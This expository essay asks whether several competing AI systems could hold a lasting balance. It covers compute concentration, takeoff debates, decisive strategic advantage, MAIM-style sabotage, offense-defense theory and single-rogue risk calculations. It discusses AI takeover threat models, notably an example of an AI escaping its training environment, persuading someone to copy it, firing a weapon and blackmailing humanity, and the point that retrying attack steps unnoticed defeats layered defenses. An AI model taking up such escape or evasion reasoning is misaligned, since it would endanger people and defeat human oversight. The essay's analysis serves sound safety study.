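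Amazon, Microsoft and Google own a large share of the world's AI computing capacity, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent from them. The biggest data center owners have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The chip supply is even more concentrated, with Nvidia designing most AI chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufacturing nearly all of the most advanced ones. US export controls limit how many of these advanced chips Chinese developers can buy.

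Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion, about half of the $581.7 billion in total AI investment.

So far this advantage hasn't produced an equally large lead in ability. In August 2026 Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) said that American companies have a commanding lead in resources "but can't seem to pull away in capabilities". The simplest explanation is that followers get much of the benefit of the leaders' spending through publications, products and staff. Another is that the leaders use much of their computing power to serve customers, which doesn't raise their scores.

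Secrecy works against those routes. The research organization METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is understandable, and the redactions could also make the technology safer, but they leave outsiders unable to check how far ahead the company is.

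Companies also restrict who may use their strongest models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their best models for exploiting software flaws. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, only delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested it. Restrictions like these keep a capability away from criminals, but also from defenders who are not registered or selected.

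### How many independent systems exist

The number of serious developers is growing. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they include xAI, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that its MAI-Thinking-1 was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. CAISI noted in late 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

Thousands of applications send their users' requests to the same few models from these developers, so a bank's assistant and a hospital's assistant may be the same model with different instructions. Models with different names can also share a base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got the improvement from further training. A hidden flaw in that base model might carry over to both versions and to every product that other companies built on either one.

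How many independent AI systems there are depends on the danger in question. If the danger is a flaw in a model, we should probably count separately trained base models, of which there are perhaps a dozen near the frontier. If the danger is that someone switches off the defending systems or takes them over, the number of companies that control the computers matters more, because a hundred different models in one company's data centers can all go offline together.

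Having the weights doesn't remove this dependence. A person who downloads GLM-5.3 can keep it forever, but needs several expensive chips to run one copy at a useful speed and data centers to run a million. In the simple model of attackers' and defenders' resources, this person adds very little to D, while the owner of a large cloud adds a great deal and can also decide whom it protects.

### What this means for the first premise

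At least three American companies now have models of broadly similar ability, and several Chinese developers are within a year of them. No released model is far enough ahead to make the others irrelevant. This is much closer to the gradual, shared progress Hanson expected than to the sudden local jump Yudkowsky described. It also fits Alexander's estimate that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the open ones.

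There is weaker evidence that the leading systems are equal in the way a balance of power requires. Kimi K3 had a high general score but still failed at the hardest attacks. A follower with a good model but few chips couldn't resist a leader for long. Outsiders also can't compare the companies' unreleased models, which are most likely to matter if a dangerous system first appears inside a laboratory.

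The data also don't show what will happen with later systems, because a lag can be measured only after followers have caught up. Even if the lag stayed the same, faster progress would widen the gap in ability. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If progress doubled in speed, the same lag would be a gap of 14 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it studied.

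The lag could change. It might grow if companies stopped releasing their best models, since competitors could no longer learn from them, or if AI did most AI research and did it fastest for whoever had the most chips. A theft or a widely copied discovery could shrink it to almost nothing. Whether a lead of a few months would be enough to dominate everyone else depends on what a system could do in that time, which no benchmark measures.

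## Would a world of several powerful AI systems last?

A world of several powerful AI systems could last for years if AI keeps improving at roughly its present speed, because a lead of a few months gives little advantage. But if AI research became automated and sped up enormously, that lead could let one project overpower all the others. The number of powers could also fall through conquest, mergers or treaties, even if every AI system did what its owners wanted.

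### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

Bostrom expects one project to win if the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, known as the takeoff, is fast. Grace (2014) sets out his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. With a lead that size, the others have time to catch up if the takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts days, the leader may finish before the second project starts its own.

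The cases in between are less obvious. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the second project is two months behind. The leader could still win, because progress might accelerate so much that the last two months bring more improvement than the first ten. Bostrom expects this acceleration after the "crossover", the point at which most of a system's further improvement comes from its own work. Even a rival that watched the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's method, and AI workers would be less likely than human staff to leak it.

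A project that got far enough ahead could make its position permanent. Bostrom (2005) notes in *What is a Singleton?* that such a project could use its better technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies it needed for its security.

### Could one project out-innovate the world?

Hanson doubts that a small project could improve faster than everyone else combined. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes intelligence as a large collection of useful mental tools, which no single project could improve at once. He compares this to industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal might have pictured a single blacksmith forging it. A project that kept its inventions secret would also lose the income from selling them.

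In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson uses the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But these tools never made the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

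In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely, because the owner of a new technology usually sells it and it spreads. The required gain is much smaller for a larger budget, however, and a company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same output.

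Yudkowsky argued, in response to Hanson, that a better basic design can beat a larger stock of knowledge. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans, yet they play no part in the human economy. Humans overtook species that had been accumulating useful abilities for millions of years longer. Hanson replied that a mind is like New York, which is valuable because of the people and businesses in it, and that few people would leave for an empty city with a better street plan.

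Current AI partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Developers need enormous amounts of human writing and computing power, as Hanson's view suggests, but one general design learns most tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks far too long, but he could still be right that no project will get far ahead of the others.

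### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could win even without a sudden jump. He started from the claim that, at several points in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. Christiano expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, Kokotajlo reasoned, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

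Kokotajlo also argued that the leader does not have to out-innovate the rest of the world, because it can use everything that others publish and add its own secret discoveries. It only has to keep those secrets for a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that some project would gain the ability to take over.

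He later found a serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the company only about five weeks ahead, and it needs ten times as many to stay a year ahead.

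Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind supplies most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for published research, so open science helps followers most when everyone is speeding up.

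The correction weakens his argument but doesn't refute it. He still thinks that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also thinks a company could gain control of its own government through lobbying and trickery, which would be much easier than defeating it in a war. In his comparison, the distance between the cars still grows, and a growing lead could be enough to decide a conflict.

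### How much a three-month lead is worth

Effective capability here means the amount of computing power that an older method would need to do equally well. If it multiplies by g each year and the follower is L months behind, the leader's effective capability is g^(L/12) times the follower's.

| Growth in effective capability | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
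|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 1.4 | 2 |
| Tenfold a year | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| A hundredfold a year | 3.2 | 10 |
| Tenfold a month | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The lag is the same in every row, so we can't tell from a measured lag of a few months whether the balance is safe. Ajeya Cotra makes this point on her blog Planned Obsolescence, where she warns that people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

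In the simple model of attackers and defenders, suppose that one project has 5 percent of the world's AI resources and everyone else has 95 percent. With an advantage of 1.4, the project's resources count as 7 percent, and the others outweigh it. To match them, it needs an advantage of 19. A three-month lead provides that advantage only if growth is about 2.7-fold a month, or roughly 130,000-fold a year.

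These figures hold only if the follower does not speed up by copying the leader and the fast growth lasts at least as long as the lag. If the follower stole the leader's method and cut its lag to one month, an advantage of 1,000 would fall to 10. If growth of tenfold a month stopped after one month, the leader's advantage would peak at about 13 and fall back to 1.4 once the follower had made the same jump.

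The most doubtful assumption is that capability turns into power. A thousandfold gain in effective computing power could mean a thousand times as many researchers working on a weapon, but the leader would still have to test, build and use it before the others caught up. Hacking needs little construction, so a lead there might matter within days, while a lead in aircraft design might take years to use.

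Progress can be fast without reaching the bottom row of the table. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. If progress were steady over those three years, a follower three months behind would trail by only about 7 percentage points. The greater danger to the balance would come afterwards, when AI could do all the research.

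### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now does much of the work of AI research, but it is unclear how much this speeds up the research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) argued that AI could already automate a major component of AI research and was speeding up everyone involved. At Google, AI wrote 25 percent of new code in October 2024 and 75 percent by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google also completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier.

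Even so, faster coding can easily have little effect on a project's total time. If coding takes up 30 percent of that time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73 percent as long as before, a speed-up of less than 1.4 times, because experiments, planning and checking are no faster.

The overall effect therefore depends on how much of the whole job AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings could show how quickly the automated share is growing. The ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates, though, and it calls the list a first attempt.

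New ideas may be the hardest part to automate. In a reply to a reader, Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, said he expected AI to keep improving greatly at engineering, but acknowledged that there is little evidence of it producing the big insights that change a field. He thought better engineering alone would still make companies faster and more efficient. Such a company would pull ahead of its rivals only if it had better AI tools or used them better.

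AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports its title with two case studies, which it calls early evidence. It also explains that benchmarks can make agents look more capable because they mostly use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify.

None of this looks like growth of tenfold a month. It is much harder to say how fast research would go if AI could do all of it. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and want more experiments.

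### Preventive attack and sabotage

A state that fears such a takeoff by a rival might attack before it begins. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming too strong later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

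Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the world multipolar. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, it may lose control of the system or use it against its rivals, and either would harm them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and since every state knows this, none would start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

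A state could escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI program in steps. Its spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Hackers or bribed employees could then secretly spoil the rival's training runs, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. If that failed, the state could openly attack data centers or their power plants, first with software and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data center would protect it from some of these attacks, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

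Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, but they say states must maintain it. States must understand one another's threats, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should build data centers far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They must also keep large numbers of AI chips away from extremists, whom threats might not deter.

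These conditions are hard to meet, and detection may be the hardest. Satellites can spot a huge data center but not a new algorithm. Outsiders have already overestimated the computation behind many of Anthropic's models, so a rival could easily misjudge which project was close to a breakthrough. Bostrom had a similar worry about small projects designed to be secret from the start.

MAIM is also weak because a state must act before its rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Since AI improves gradually, governments might disagree about when a project has become intolerable. If capability grew tenfold a month, a month's delay would leave the leader's AI ten times as capable.

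Sabotage may also fail to do lasting damage. Destroying a data center doesn't destroy what the researchers know, and they may have copies of the model elsewhere. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's most valuable project could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

The threat of sabotage may not stay mutual, either. The state with the best AI would probably be best at protecting its own data centers and sabotaging everyone else's. It could then use sabotage to keep its rivals down, so a practice meant to prevent a monopoly would help create one. MAIM looks most useful while the powers are nearly equal and progress is slow enough for governments to respond, which is also when a balance would need the least help.

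An arms race could end the balance through an accident that none of the competitors wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was defeat. By comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

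### From many powers to one without a rogue AI

A multipolar world can become a singleton while every AI system obeys its owners. The simplest route is conquest. A government with a large enough lead could order its AI systems to disarm its rivals.

Mergers can have the same result more slowly. Christiano expected groups to form coalitions and share technology until at most a handful of competing factions remained. Suppose five companies each have 20 percent of the world's AI resources. If two merge, the new company has 40 percent, and the other three may merge to keep up, which would leave two powers without any conquest. Balancing against a strong rival can therefore reduce the number of powers if the alliances become permanent.

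Governments could speed up consolidation. Bostrom expected states that foresaw a takeoff to monitor the leading projects or take control of them. If the US government took over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI work, three of the strongest developers would become one power. The number of AI systems can also overstate the number of independent powers. Astral Codex Ten describes a future with millions of AI systems, in which all the copies of one company's model might share values and act as a single faction. With three to ten companies able to train such models, there would be only three to ten factions.

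Treaties are the most peaceful route to a singleton, a world order in which one agency has the final say. A singleton can be an elected government, and Bostrom thinks it could even be a self-enforcing moral code, if its followers favor one another so strongly that everyone else has to join. It can still contain many independent groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

Most treaties don't create a singleton. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, but both remained sovereign, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. An AI treaty would create a singleton only if it could stop every member, including the strongest, from breaking or leaving it. Governments would feel pressure to make a treaty that strong because weaker ones are hard to trust. "AI 2040", a plan that Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed with Lawfare, proposes an intermediate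 step. The United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that they could delay superintelligence without racing.

A disaster could make a stronger agreement popular. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. But even then, states are reluctant to give up control. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear weapons technology under an international body.

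Bostrom thought in 2005 that Earth would more likely than not end up with a singleton. The change may be hard to reverse, so even a small yearly risk would add up. If a multipolar world had a 2 percent chance of becoming a permanent singleton each year, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. This calculation assumes a singleton would last, but Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) questions whether any agency could stay unified and stable enough to rule forever. Human empires have usually split eventually, though copies of one AI might hold together better than generals and governors do.

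### Conditions for lasting plurality

In 2008 Hanson listed factors that make the best competitor in an industry much better than the rest, and Yudkowsky suggested several more. Most of the conditions below come from their list, and the last comes from Bostrom. He thought that surveillance would make a singleton easier to form and that encryption might make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

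| Condition | Several powers are likely to last if | One power is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Followers have time to respond | A few months' lead becomes overwhelming |
| Spread of ideas | Research, staff and products carry methods to rivals | One project keeps its methods secret |
| Kind of progress | It comes from many small improvements | It depends on a few crucial discoveries |
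| Supplies | Each power needs parts or energy from the others | One power can make everything itself |
| Effect of winning | Success brings little advantage in the next round | Each success brings more money, chips and data |
| Surveillance | Powers can protect their systems from outsiders | One authority can find and stop every rival |

Some features of today's AI industry favor a lasting balance among several systems, and others favor a single leader. Ideas still spread within months, and no country makes advanced chips entirely by itself. But the leading companies are becoming more secretive, and success brings them customers and investors who pay for more computing power. The speed of progress probably matters most, because if AI improved fast enough, there would be no time for ideas to spread or for suppliers to cut the leader off.

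People can influence some of these conditions. Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell access to any model they use internally, so that no company could keep its strongest system to itself. She also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and an outside body to verify that they do both. She is more doubtful about keeping several companies evenly matched, because it would be hard to arrange and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

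## When does attack beat defense, and can one rogue be enough?

Attack tends to beat defense when a target has more weak points than the defender can afford to protect and the attacker can strike faster than anyone can repair the damage. If a single act can do harm that nobody can stop or undo, one rogue system can cause a catastrophe even if thousands of others serve people. Taking over the world is much harder for a rogue system, because it would have to keep winning after its first success.

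In the simple model of attackers and defenders, canceling one unit of attack took k units of defense, with k fixed. In reality, k varies with the kind of attack and changes as both sides spend more.

### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of international security have studied k for decades as the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea influential in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that when one state arms to make itself safer, it usually makes its neighbors less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage, since a state can then protect itself without frightening others much. To judge the balance, he asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each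 dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether, with the forces it already has, it does better to strike first or to wait.

Leaders can badly misjudge whether attack or defense is stronger. In 1914 most European governments expected a short war that would reward whoever attacked first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders such an advantage that the western front barely moved for years.

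Critics doubt that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists their objections. Many weapons serve both attack and defense, and several researchers who tested the theory concluded that it failed to explain who won battles or how often wars broke out. Some definitions also make the theory circular. If the balance is defined to include everything that makes conquest easy, then predicting that easy conquest leads to war explains very little.

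In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces defending it. Lynn-Jones proposes measuring it with a yearly experiment. An army would give one commander a fixed budget to defend a position, then give the attacking commander more and more money until the attack succeeded, say, 90 percent of the time. AI makes this kind of test more practical for hacking, because copies of a model can attack and defend the same simulated network thousands of times. But the result would hold only for that network and those models.

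The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that there are as many offense-defense balances as there are conflicts. In its main example, an invader must spend three times as much as a mountainous neighbor to seize half the neighbor's land. Seizing all of it might cost the invader only as much as the neighbor spends on defense, because the neighbor has too few people to guard the whole country. In another example, a wall backfires by making it safe for a third country to attack with a contagious pathogen. That country had secretly stockpiled the pathogen but never used it, for fear that it would spread back across the border.

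Whether AI favors defense depends on the conflict. Even if AI helped defenders in most conflicts, a rogue system could look for an exception.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use the example of a border wall to show that k depends on how much both sides invest. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, but spending twice as much extends the wall along the whole border and may stop the enemy completely. France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

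Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of hacking. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If each side searches at random, the attacker ends up with A × (N − D) / N usable flaws on average. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives the following results.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker has |
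|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, better tools on both sides help the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side can find more than half the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because the defender misses so few. The value of k rises and falls in the same way. If the defender has found 10 flaws, an attacker who needs nine usable ones must find 10, so k is 1. If the defender has found 50, the attacker must find only 18, and k is about 2.8. At 90, k is back to 1, and if the defender has found more than 91, the attacker can't get nine usable flaws however much it searches.

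However, defenders are safe only near the end of this process. If one flaw is enough for a break-in, a defender who searches as hard as the attacker must find 99 of the 100 flaws before the attacker's expected number of flaws falls below one.

The model is too favorable to defenders because it assumes that nobody writes new code and that the defender's fixes reach every computer at once. But it also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

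Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. The first is that fully covering a weak point stops attacks there. The second is that a defender with enough money can cover every weak point, and the third is that a defender with less money has to leave some open. The fourth is that the attack can succeed only by getting through at least one of them.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 90 percent of the time. On average, one missile gets through if the enemy fires 10, and 100 get through if it fires 1,000. The ship can't build a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they are far from certain.

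Whether AI helps defenders in the long run therefore depends on whether a threat is more like the wall or the missiles. For hacking, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts the same sequence as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which attackers gain in the short term and defenders in the long term.

### What decides the balance in a given domain

The number of weak points matters because an attacker can choose among them. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used false information to make Germany spread its forces across many possible landing sites, leaving fewer troops at the real ones. The cost of protecting each point matters just as much. A software company can send a fix to a million computers for almost nothing, but protecting a million people from a new virus takes a million doses of vaccine.

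Speed can outweigh both. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein compare the time the leading system needs to prepare an attack with the time the second system needs to prepare a defense, plus the lag between them. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defense time.

If the leader is four months ahead and can prepare its attack in three months, it wins even if the second system could build a defense overnight. If the attack takes a year to prepare, the second system has eight months to get ready. The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, that a finished defense always works, and that humans don't step in to disable the leader. It is most useful for showing that a lag of a few months can leave enough time to defend against a slow attack but not a fast one.

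Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. It lets defenders punish the attacker, which may deter others, and it tells them what to shut down. But it can be slow. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect. A rogue AI may not fear punishment, but defenders who traced it to a data center could still cut its power.

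The last factor is whether anyone can reverse the damage. A bank can cancel a fraudulent transfer, and a hospital can restore its records from a backup. But nobody can bring back people killed in an attack, and a contagious virus keeps spreading after its maker has been arrested. Defenders can tolerate frequent successful attacks if the damage is reversible, but they may not be able to tolerate even one if it is permanent.

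### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray balls are inventions with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't uninvent a technology.

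He illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and batteries, and the secret would eventually have got out. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few hundred would probably have done it, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

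Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the world's current condition, in which states can't reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

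He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals or small groups bring it about | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause mass destruction and have strong reasons to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
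| 2b | Very many people each have a reason to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees |
| 0 | A new technology has a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Type 1 matters most for rogue AI, and it explains why a majority of good actors may not help. Bostrom compares two technologies, either of which a group of five semi-skilled people could master in a year. The first gives the group a single bulky nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive, because each group could destroy only one target and police would catch some of the groups. The second gives the group a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. Civilization would probably fall within a few years in that case, even if nearly everybody in the world were trying to prevent it.

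Barak rejected Bostrom's hypothesis partly on the grounds that large attacks are much harder than small ones. That argument works well for the bombs but badly for the pathogen, which multiplies by itself. He also proposed comparing the computing power on each side, but that comparison is of little use when the defenders have more of it and still can't stop or undo the attack.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One commenter on the forum thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing will eventually draw a black ball. New inventions can also protect against old ones, and Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends when an affordable defense appears. His main remedies are far stronger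 policing and global governance, but these raise other problems.

Few people would use such a weapon, because mass death would defeat most violent groups' aims. As *Who shapes global risk* points out, it makes little sense to kill the people you want to free. A misaligned AI might have aims that don't involve people, so this restraint might not apply to it once it could manage without human workers.

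### The single-rogue calculation

If each of n systems has a chance p of attempting a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that a particular system makes no attempt is 1 − p. If the systems behave independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) applies this reasoning to accidents. In its example, 500 people in a world of 10 billion each have a button that would destroy everything. If each had a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, civilization would have a 99 percent chance of ending within a decade.

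Suppose there are 10,000 AI systems and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting a catastrophe. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year is then 63 percent. If defenders stop 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent per year and about 39 percent over 50 years.

| Number of systems | Chance of an attempt each year | Chance of success if defenders stop 99% | Chance of success if defenders stop 99.99% |
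|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |

Increasing the number of systems from 10,000 to a million raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 63 percent. Defenders would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts to bring it back to 1 percent.

Defending against many more attackers may take fewer resources than it seems. If each layer of defense independently stops 90 percent of attempts, two layers stop 99 percent and four stop 99.99 percent. Going from two layers to four would therefore keep the expected number of successful attacks the same against a hundred times as many attackers. This would take two hundred times as much defense in total, but only twice as much per attacker. A hundredfold increase in AI systems would also supply many more defenders if most of the new systems served humans.

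The risk depends heavily on whether the systems fail independently. If each of 10,000 systems has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack each year, the yearly chance of at least one attempt is 63 percent. If all 10,000 are instead copies of one model, with a shared flaw that has the same chance of appearing each year, the yearly chance of any attempt falls to 0.01 percent. But if the flaw did appear, all 10,000 would attack at once, and defenders who stopped 99 percent would miss about 100. Some of the defenders might also be copies of that model and share the flaw.

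Whether the defense fails independently each time matters just as much. The table assumes that every attempt has its own 1 percent chance of getting through. Suppose instead that the defenses have a 1 percent chance of containing a hole that every attacker would find, and otherwise have no holes. Then the chance of a catastrophe never rises above 1 percent, however many systems there are. Real defenses probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the odds change as defenders learn from failed attacks what to fix and later attackers may learn what to avoid.

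Nobody knows the real value of p, which also depends on what counts as an attempt, since breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from trying to kill a billion people. So we can't use the calculation to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. But it does show that, as long as the risk is small, making each system safer so that p falls to a tenth reduces the risk about as much as cutting the defenders' failure rate to a tenth.

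Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligences to a world with one. If only one in ten is aligned, a lone superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, whereas among many, some will almost certainly be aligned and can defend human interests. Their argument holds if the aligned minority can bargain or fight on people's behalf, but not if a single misaligned system can end the contest in one act.

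### Does losing one domain mean losing everything?

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that if a rogue AI can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, such as hacking or biology, strong defenses in other domains won't help. They call this the single domain theorem.

The claim that an AI can take over by winning a domain sufficient for takeover is true by definition, so the question is whether any domain is sufficient. In Otto and SammyDMartin's own example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. The AI has to succeed at hacking, persuasion, control of a weapon and blackmail, so the example depends on several domains rather than one. Defenders could stop it in the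 laboratory, at the weapon's controls or after the first shot.

Attacks that require several steps favor defenders if each step gives them a separate chance to interrupt. Suppose an attack has six steps and defenders stop each one half the time. The attack succeeds once in 64 tries, or about 1.6 percent. But this assumes that a failed step ends the attack. An AI that could try each step five times without anyone noticing would complete a given step 97 percent of the time and the whole attack about 83 percent of the time. Blocking an attempt is therefore far more useful if defenders also notice it and can end the attack.

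AI may also give defenders less time to respond. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that human speed often limits cyberattacks, and that future AI might carry out every step by itself, from scouting the target to damaging it. Defenders would have as many chances to interrupt an attack as before, but only minutes to act on each one.

If the attack succeeds anyway, defenders can still limit the harm. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Suppose prevention fails 10 percent of the time, response 20 percent and resilience 5 percent. All three then fail together 0.1 percent of the time. As the paper points out, halving the failure rate of any one layer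 halves the total, so defenders may do better to improve a stronger layer than the weakest one if that is easier.

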